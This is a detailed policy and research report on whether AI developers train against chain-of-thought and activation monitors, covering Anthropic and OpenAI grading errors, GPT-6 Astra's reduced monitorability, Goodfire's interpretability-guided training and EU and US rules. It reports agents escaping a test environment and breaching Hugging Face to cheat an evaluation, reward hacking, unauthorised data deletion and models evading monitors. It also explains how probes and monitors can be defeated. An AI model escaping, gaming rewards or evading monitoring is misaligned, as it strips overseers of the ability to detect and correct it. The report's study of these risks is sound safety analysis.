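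|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No figure | Anthropic seems to have had unclear priorities about avoiding it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | Technical error that went unnoticed for a long time |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts | Graders had access by accident |

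Redwood speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. A commenter quoted a statement, apparently from Anthropic, that the larger error affected only office work, graphical interface use and a small set of science and maths tasks. That limited scope would fit Redwood's explanation.

Redwood argues that the 8 percent error would have been easy to find. An auditor would read exactly what the reward function received for 100 random episodes. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 look clean is

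$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002$$

or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 is much harder to catch this way. At one faulty sample in 10,000, the same audit would find a fault only 1 percent of the time, and an auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance. Redwood's other suggestion suits rare errors better. Software can change the chain of thought, leave the rest of the episode as it was, and see whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

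OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when graders see a model's chain of thought, and ran it on past training. It found that this had happened in part of the training of some recent models. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this, so even specialists who followed the subject closely had not known about it.

OpenAI then investigated whether the exposure had done harm, and showed Redwood a draft of its findings. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found monitorability unaffected, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern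 the news had raised.

The remaining concern is about effects too small for these tests. Graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree with one another about 3 percent of the time just because their prompts differ, so the comparison could miss an effect on 1 percent of scores. The reviewer guesses that the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. The number of tokens in attempts where the reasoning changed the score could then be as high as

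$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

The reviewer thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than almost any study of the problem has used. OpenAI's experiments partly address this, since all but one exposed more samples than the training of any released model did. OpenAI found no substantial change in the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training might affect occasional admissions of a bad goal differently, and the reviewer thinks there is roughly a 3 percent chance that the exposure taught the models to omit them.

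### A fall in monitorability without direct grading

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to meaningfully reduce the monitorability of models' chains of thought. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with Astra in September 2026, reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, which gave the monitor less to read. Among longer chains of similar length, Astra was nearly as monitorable as GPT-5.6 Sol in several tests but less so in others.

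OpenAI also measured how well its models could control the form of their reasoning, for example by writing it entirely in lower case when told to. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. OpenAI considers this ability undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning may also be able to hide it. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to.

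OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. Yet Astra gained more control over its reasoning during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. As it did, it also became better at solving problems without writing anything out. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

If OpenAI is right about the grading, keeping graders away from the chain of thought was not enough to keep the reasoning informative. Redwood's reviewer had already given reasons to expect this. Rewarding a model's outputs can also change its written reasoning, and OpenAI sometimes trains models on text from earlier models, which may pass on the earlier models' habits. Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood, suspects that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because their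 reasoning and answers aren't sharply separated. Training on the answer would then affect the reasoning too, and Greenblatt thinks this matters more than the accidents.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that OpenAI still optimises the chain of thought on purpose through deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason about safety policies before they answer. The commenter says OpenAI has not shown that this avoids obfuscation. A rule about graders doesn't cover this kind of training, so a developer that wants an informative chain of thought has to check that it is still informative after training, as well as control the training method.

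OpenAI does publish such measurements. It has added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models, going back to o3, and has released much of its test suite so that other developers can report theirs. In the Astra card, OpenAI said it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This is the nearest thing to a commitment in these documents, but OpenAI gave no figure for the limit, and the exception could be large.

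### Probes in training runs, and what they cost

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought it would have to extend chain-of-thought monitoring or add other methods, such as activation monitoring. By the time Astra came out, OpenAI had begun to read activations during training. In July, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out its response in August.

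Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's classifiers read a model's activations at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

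In early 2026, Nanda thought engineering difficulty would keep probes out of frontier training. To put a probe score in the reward, a developer has to read activations while the model writes, or run the finished text through the model again. He thought the second option was easier to build, but it adds computation. He also expected resistance because frontier training is delicate and a failure is very expensive. His critic replied that a probe needs a trivial amount of memory and computing power, and that developers already add many kinds of tasks and feedback late in training. Nanda also thought refitting a probe in the middle of a run would be very annoying, while the critic thought it wouldn't be that bad.

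OpenAI's monitoring suggests that the critic was closer to the truth about the reward version. A company that reads activations throughout its training runs already has most of what that version needs and would mainly have to add the score to the reward. Putting a probe in the loss would still require changes to the training calculation. Nanda forecast that no frontier developer would soon train on internals without major gains and serious political will, and the monitoring doesn't refute that. But at OpenAI, at least, the engineering work is no longer much of a barrier, so the company would have to choose not to do it.

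In a comment thread, Nanda wrote that his team would be the obvious one at Google DeepMind to approach about such training, because he is already interested in it and it could be useful for safety. One researcher's comment doesn't establish what the company does or would permit.

A ban on showing graders the chain of thought would not stop a developer from training on probes. OpenAI's classifiers read the activations behind every token, including those in the chain of thought. If the classifiers' scores entered the reward, training would put pressure on the reasoning even though no grader had read it. OpenAI says the scores go to investigators instead. They can still influence training through people, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists finding ways to improve alignment as one purpose of monitoring. Mowshowitz wanted to limit this indirect pressure but not prohibit it.

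### What release decisions rest on

The protection a ban would offer depends on how much developers rely on reading models' internals. Nanda said in early 2026 that Anthropic had only very recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, and he called its uses there "experimental and non-load-bearing". He added that, apart from probes that detect misuse, nobody had really shown that reading internals does anything important yet.

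His judgement still seems to hold for the decision to release Astra. The tests in the card's alignment section use the model's behaviour and its written reasoning, and OpenAI says its alignment evaluations make it confident in deploying the model. The same section mentions activation monitoring as one of the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI is investigating.

One of those tests shows how much can depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the final turn. A monitor that judged the chain of thought flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. But Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The number of flags is the number of real cases multiplied by the share that the monitor catches, so the two models could have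 misbehaved equally often if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was

$$\frac{34}{73} \approx 47\%$$

of its rate for Sol. So large a drop seems unlikely. Many of the serious cases involve visible actions, such as deleting data without permission, and in separate tests Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only actions. Still, a smaller drop could account for part of the improvement.

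The same difficulty affects OpenAI's count of how often the models recognised a test. In these tasks, Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 9.6 percent of attempts, and Sol's did in 2.8 percent. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that counts based on written reasoning can be much too low. An auditor could check Astra's count with a similar tool for translating activations.

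Activation readings have a more established role in OpenAI's monitoring of training. In October, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* described probes as the first of several layers. OpenAI had replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a favourable test, because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident. Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

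Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, since the other layers read the model's reasoning and actions. But if the later layers examine only what the probes pass on, the system can never catch more than the probes do. If the probes catch 90 percent of incidents and investigators confirm 90 percent of those, the system catches 81 percent. Training a model to satisfy the probes could then disable the later layers too. A ban on such training would therefore mainly protect live monitoring at OpenAI, while at Anthropic it would protect a tool that auditors have used before release.

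### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody can tell from a released model whether a grader had access to its chain of thought, and the same is true of training on probes. OpenAI also keeps the exact reasoning from users. In November, its *Combatting adversarial distillation* defended this as a protection against people who would extract a model's capabilities. Evaluators with special access also face limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and to its chain of thought for two of them. It compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

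OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how much reinforcement learning it used. Redwood's reviewer calls this the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account of accidental grading, because without it an outsider can't work out how much pressure a slight bias in the graders adds up to. The reviewer found the account very reasonable assuming the missing facts favour OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" assuming OpenAI reports selectively. The four outside groups that OpenAI agreed to admit in November may learn more, though Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is restricted in what it may publish.

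OpenAI has since proposed giving monitorability a larger role. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed limits on capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. The criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

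Under such a rule, a company's permission to build a stronger model would depend on its monitorability results, so the company would have a reason to train for good results. OpenAI already lists "training schemes which encourage monitorability without incentivizing obfuscation" among its research projects. Whoever applied the rule would therefore need some tests that the developer has never trained on.

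## The dispute over Goodfire's plan to guide training

On 5 February 2026, Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The same day, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, published an essay for Goodfire on its plan for "intentional design", which means using interpretability to steer what a model learns during training. Critics soon asked whether a company with this plan and this much investment could avoid selling the method to frontier developers, whose models auditors most need to examine.

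Besides guiding training, Goodfire wanted to debug and monitor models, and to extract scientific knowledge from models that outperform people in fields such as biology. It said it was "beginning to invest more energy" in training. It named Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, and invited teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems" to get in touch.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, had already invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. According to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Goodfire then planned "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called research into the mechanisms inside neural networks "among the best bets" for making them understandable and steerable.

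### McGrath's reasons

McGrath objects to guess-and-check mainly because developers spend enormous sums on a training run and find out only afterwards what the model learned. Developers try to anticipate unwanted lessons, like the pirate voice in Goodfire's example, and add enough varied data to outweigh them. McGrath thinks reinforcement learning makes this almost impossible, because the model generates its own experience, which nobody can read beforehand.

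He compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which acts without measuring its effect, like a heater on a timer. He wants a closed loop, like a thermostat, in which interpretability tools would measure what training does. For each training example, a tool would label what the model was about to learn, and a language model following written principles would decide what to keep.

He also expects the method to let models learn from fewer examples. A reward is a single number, but a person can explain in a sentence what was wrong with an answer, and interpretability might turn that explanation into changes to particular parts of the network. If he is right, the method would appeal even to developers with no special interest in safety.

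### The critics' case

Much of the argument took place in comments on an online forum. One critic described Goodfire as a lab whose "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. The critic expected this to make interpretability harder overall.

Critics also defended guess-and-check because its crudeness helps keep audits reliable. If developers can't steer a model's internals during training, they aren't training those internals to look good, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong has some reason to trust that result. McGrath worries that developers discover faults too late, while the critics worry that audits would stop being trustworthy. Both concerns are reasonable, and the choice between the two methods depends on whether closed-loop training would prevent more faults than it would hide.

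Another commenter doubted that choosing among labelled lessons would avoid the usual problem. The commenter argued that unless developers identified and correctly interpreted every component of an update, training would push the unwanted lesson into the parts they didn't understand. McGrath agrees that this happens when developers simply delete part of the gradient. He says Goodfire has found other ways to modify the gradient that training has not got around so far, but outsiders can't test this claim without the details.

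The commercial objection was that Goodfire's investors must expect a return, and that frontier training is where most of the money is.

### Whether frontier developers would buy it

Nanda replied that training on interpretability seemed to be one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits. He said everything he had seen the company do for a real customer involved something else. McGrath confirmed this. McGrath had thanked Nanda for comments on the essay, so Nanda probably knew more than most people about the company's thinking, but he wasn't entirely detached.

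A critic replied that, on the contrary, several people who had worked with Goodfire, or knew people there, had said this kind of training was central to its finances and sales pitches. This is hearsay from unnamed people, with no figures or documents to support it, and deserves little weight. McGrath is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in the answer.

McGrath argued that frontier developers would be "terrible customers". Each would want exclusive rights, so Goodfire could sell to only one, and the deal would have to be enormous. That price would give the developer a strong incentive to build the method itself, since its staff already do similar work. The method would also probably require major changes to the developer's training software, which Goodfire could hardly arrange without revealing how the method worked.

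The last point surprised a critic, who thought a developer could add an interpretability score to the reward late in training without rebuilding much. OpenAI's monitoring of activations suggests the critic was right. But if the method is that easy to add, developers have less reason to buy it from Goodfire, which strengthens McGrath's argument that they would build their own.

McGrath would not rule out leading developers as customers. He said Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring for models in use, or modest training methods, such as ones that reduce false claims. He also said that a really good alignment technique would be worthless unless somebody used it "when it counts", and that he had yet to work out how that would happen. This weakens his reassurance about customers, because if the research is meant to align the most capable models, their developers will eventually have to adopt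 it, whether or not they pay Goodfire.

McGrath committed Goodfire to not working on superintelligence that improves itself. A critic pointed out that leading developers openly pursue this, and asked whether the commitment ruled them out as customers. McGrath did not accept that it did.

The critic instead expected a frontier developer to buy all of Goodfire after using its products or working with it for a while. The buyer would get exclusive rights and could see how everything worked, so most of McGrath's reasons why a sale was unlikely would no longer apply.

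### What should come before frontier use

McGrath conceded much to the critics on safety. He wrote in the forum discussion that he would endorse such training in a frontier run only if researchers had a strong way to keep some interpretability tools valid for testing. Within weeks of the announcement, he repeated the point in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said developers shouldn't use these methods on frontier models at the current level of understanding, and that Goodfire must not disrupt Anthropic's plan to use interpretability as a test set.

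He suggested auditing games as one way to establish this. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Goodfire would have to show that auditors do at least as well on models trained with its methods as on models trained without them. This is a good test because the first team knows the flaw is there even when every tool misses it. However, it covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

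Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said the company was for now using the methods on problems that it could measure carefully and where failure would do little harm, such as false claims. He wouldn't recommend using them to make a model less deceptive, and he acknowledged that deception might have to stay off limits permanently.

A critic welcomed McGrath's condition and agreed that research on separating training tools from testing tools was valuable, but doubted that Goodfire was the best organisation to do it. One reason was that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. McGrath called the concern fair and said that the default paperwork no longer included such agreements. The critic also alleged that some of the agreements were secret. McGrath declined to go into details, so the only evidence for this is the critic's word. The agreements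 matter because former employees are among the few people who could reveal that a company had broken its own rules on training.

### What Goodfire published and sold afterwards

For several months, most of Goodfire's published work did not involve rewarding models based on readings of their internals. On 25 February it published a post on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, so it was already building tools for very large models. Goodfire's *Research* lists two relevant releases from June, a monitor that detects when a model is aware it is being tested and a method for predicting, before training begins, what a dataset will teach.

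In September, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training methods openly, described a project in which Goodfire used Ai2's materials to predict changes in a language model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. The project achieves part of what McGrath wanted. A developer could act on the findings by removing or changing the examples, which would put much less pressure on the model's internals than penalising a probe score.

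In its 5 November paper, Goodfire included probe signals in the training reward. Booth reported that the models learned to open the forbidden answer file almost every time under ordinary training, and that Goodfire says its technique sharply reduces such cheating. Early tests suggested it could also make models less likely to flatter users and medical-image models less likely to rely on misleading clues. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, said the company is betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read.

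The experiment fits Balsam's limits in one respect, since researchers can check whether a model opened a file. But reward hacking is much closer than false claims are to the misbehaviour auditors look for. Goodfire had described the July attack on Hugging Face as an unusually stark example of reward hacking, because OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. If Fel's bet succeeds, frontier developers will have an obvious use for the method, and the auditing games McGrath proposed will become urgent.

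Goodfire also turned intentional design into a product. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, it advertises Silico, a workspace where teams train and debug models, as "the first platform for intentional model design". On its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, the company promises customers precise control over training with less data and says it cut false claims by 58 percent "by using interpretability to guide model training". This overstates the role of training, since more than half of the reduction is possible without it.

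Training is therefore more prominent in Goodfire's marketing than Nanda's description suggests, though marketing doesn't show where the revenue comes from. Balsam said in the interview that the company's deals start at seven figures and that its customers include life sciences and finance businesses, as well as governments. He said much of the company's work adapting customers' models still used conventional training methods, but he expected it to move towards intentional design over time. His account supports Nanda on what customers were buying in early 2026 and the critics on where the company was heading.

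### OpenAI's reported interest

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The report described talks, but not an agreed purchase, according to Seyfferth's (2026) summary of 16 November, *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*.

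The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire, who argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. He now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

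Nanda worries that such descriptions may be incomplete, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could still combine with others to contribute to a harmful plan. Cammarata estimates about 90 percent for a newer model, but Mowshowitz warned in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 percent figure. He still considered the work an important advance.

The talks make the critic's forecast of an acquisition look perceptive. Within months of McGrath's reply, OpenAI was reportedly considering a price more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire would have to sign 5,000 deals at $1 million each to take in as much money. But OpenAI was reportedly interested in explaining what its agents had done and in understanding networks, both uses that the critics support. Whether OpenAI also wanted the training methods is unknown.

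### Incentives for and against protecting audits

Goodfire has a commercial reason to keep monitoring effective. Balsam pointed out that the company sells guardrails for models in use and would ruin that product if its training methods made models impossible to monitor. The incentive is real, but a customer may mistake a lack of alerts from a damaged probe for success. The incentive also extends only to Goodfire's own monitors, while an audit may depend on tools that belong to the developer or to an outside evaluator.

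Researchers can see directly whether their interpretability tools made training produce the result they wanted, and can improve the tools accordingly. McGrath considers this an advantage of intentional design. There is no comparable way yet to measure harm to later audits. A company under pressure to show progress will tend to improve what it can measure, even if its staff take the risk to audits seriously.

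Secrecy makes auditing harder, because auditors need to know which tools a developer has used in training. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire was holding back some methods for commercial reasons and to leave itself "a line of retreat" if they proved dangerous. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell which one applies to a particular method.

Goodfire's case shows that a company can turn a disputed research idea into a product and attract a frontier developer's interest in less than a year. It is much weaker evidence that commercial pressure damages audits, because there is no public evidence that Goodfire has sold a training method to a frontier developer or that its methods have damaged an audit. If Goodfire refused to sell its methods, that alone would achieve little, because OpenAI already runs its own probes and Goodfire has published its method for reducing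 false claims in enough detail for others to copy. Frontier developers probably feel the strongest commercial pressure, since they would gain the most from cheaper or better-behaved models and could use such methods without telling anyone.

McGrath's conditions for frontier use depend on Goodfire staying independent. He stated them in an essay, an interview and forum comments, none of which would bind a developer that bought the company.

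## What laws, codes and voluntary agreements require

No law imposes conditions like McGrath's on frontier developers. As of December 2026, neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI mentions training on activations or on the chain of thought. New York and Illinois have modelled their laws on California's. But developers who sign a voluntary European code must report the limitations of their safety measures, and one of the code's examples is training that makes later misbehaviour harder to identify.

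### What developers must write down for European regulators

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, it must include training techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. A probe score in the reward is part of what the model is optimised for, so a developer ought to record it. The documentation isn't public, but under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the European Commission can demand it and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

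Developers of the most capable models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks. They can show that they have done so by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is optional, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

A company that signs must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases a model. The report must give a high-level description of the training method and how it differs from the one used for the company's other models. It must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. The example above comes from this last requirement, under which a developer should disclose if training on examples of bad behaviour "makes identifying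 future instances of such behaviour more difficult". The example concerns training on examples rather than on a detector's score, but the harm is the one Yudkowsky described, and a regulator could easily apply the requirement to training that uses a probe in the reward.

A developer might avoid this requirement by not calling the training a safety mitigation. Goodfire's work on false claims, for instance, could count as an ordinary quality improvement. The developer would then have to provide only the high-level description of its training method, and "reinforcement learning with several automated graders" might be enough.

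The Code also requires signatories to report changes that affect how well their mitigations work, such as a less legible chain of thought. A signatory whose new model wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does, would probably have to tell the AI Office. In the same report, signatories must outline the techniques they intend to use on the model over the next six months, so the AI Office could learn of a plan to train on probes beforehand.

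The public would learn much less than the AI Office, which would receive the unredacted report. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it, so a company that regarded its probe rewards as a trade secret could leave them out.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena argues that developers don't have to disclose the judgements behind their safety claims, such as what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. This is slightly overstated for signatories, who must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know which decisions to ask about, and it could easily overlook the decision about whether to hold a probe out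 of training.

### What evaluators may see

The Code requires independent outside evaluations of most new systemic-risk models, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators should get adequate access, including access to activations, gradients and chains of thought "as appropriate". They should also get relevant training data and past evaluation results. The list doesn't mention reward functions, though its phrase "other technical details" could cover them.

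These provisions would let an evaluator fit a new probe to the finished model, a check that Wehner and Fritz and others recommend. Evaluators should also have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, if one exists. If the developer added the probe penalty in a separate stage at the end, this version might come from before that stage, and the evaluator could compare it with the finished model. If the penalty was part of the reward throughout reinforcement learning, there may be no such version.

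Evaluators also need enough time, because fitting and testing probes takes longer than asking a model questions. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days.

The Code contains one restriction on training. When independent evaluators study a released model, signatories may not train on the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission. The restriction doesn't cover the developer's own probes. But if an evaluator builds a probe and never gives it to the developer, it can serve as a held-out monitor. The developer can't train against it directly, though training against similar probes could still weaken it.

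### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if a company's documents aren't enough to assess compliance, or if the Office is investigating systemic risks. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about internal testing and safeguards. It could use the dialogue to ask which monitors had influenced training.

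*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission request the model's weights and source code, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission's access may match or exceed that of the company's own employees. An evaluator with this much access could read activations and fit probes without relying on the developer's tools. This power less clearly covers the code that calculated rewards during training, because the regulation concerns access to the model, and a company might argue that its training code isn't part of the model. Article 91 would probably be a safer basis for requesting that code.

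The Commission can also tell a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. The stated purpose is to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Without those logs, the developer also can't train on the tests, deliberately or by accident.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the people who know the most about interpretability, since many work for the developers or sell to them.

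So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring of released models. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself.

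The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the summer then took up much of the Commission's attention. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the AI Office had sent both companies further questions about the attacks. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Since it can miss an attack on another company, it is unlikely to learn that a developer has changed a reward function unless it asks.

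In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps as late as January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. The AI Act exempts some research activities, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The exemption's scope also matters for interpretability-guided training, because a broad exemption would let a developer experiment with probe rewards on an unreleased model without having to explain this to the Commission. Signatories to the Code have less room to do this, because the Code also applies to development before release.

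### Three state laws in the United States

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to describe the reward used in training.

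Two other provisions are more relevant. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They must also report certain critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that had learned to evade a probe might fit this description, but the developer would first have to notice the evasion, which obfuscation makes less likely.

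New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act closely follows California's law in many respects. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which adds yearly audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

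| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |

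The Illinois audit applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include having and following a safety framework. The auditor does not audit the model itself and could complete the work without examining its activations.

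The audit could still uncover this kind of training if the developer had promised to avoid it. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as moving from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that those processes work as intended. If a framework promised that graders would never see the chain of thought, an auditor could check by sampling training episodes, as Redwood suggested. Such sampling would almost certainly have found the error that affected 8 percent of Anthropic's episodes. If the framework made no such promise, the auditor would have nothing to compare the training with. A developer that makes specific promises therefore takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

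LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the subjects an Illinois framework must address, including outside evaluations and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. The summary lists no separate duty to explain how a model was trained. The penalties are small by these companies' standards: Carahsoft, a technology supplier, puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

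Employees may be a more likely source of information than auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California protects whistleblowers who report dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk. Illinois adds confidential reporting channels, and the European Commission has opened a tool for confidential reports, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. An engineer who saw a probe score enter the reward would know about it immediately, while an outside auditor might need weeks to infer it. But the engineer would also have to believe the practice was dangerous or illegal, which is hard to establish when no rule mentions it.

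California legislators have also introduced SB 813, on outside certification of AI developers, and AB 1405, on a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill concerns how developers train AI systems.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

The United States has no federal law on the subject. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord has no legal force. An external auditor might discover that a company trains models on signals from its monitors, but only if the company let the auditor examine training.

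The pledges to embed evaluators could achieve more. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working alongside the training staff can ask what goes into the reward and look at the code, instead of having to infer the reward from the finished model.

The value of this access depends on terms that each company sets. An evaluator admitted only to test finished models would have little advantage over one outside the company. An evaluator who can see training may still face limits on what it can publish, as Apollo does. If evaluators could publish only one thing about training, a list of the monitors that influenced it would be the most useful.

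### A deception probe in the reward

Suppose a developer has a probe that flags 8 percent of a model's answers in a test for deception. The developer subtracts the probe's score from the reward, continues training, and repeats the test. The probe now flags 0.2 percent of answers. The developer puts this figure in its safety report as evidence that the model rarely deceives people, and doesn't mention that it trained on the probe.

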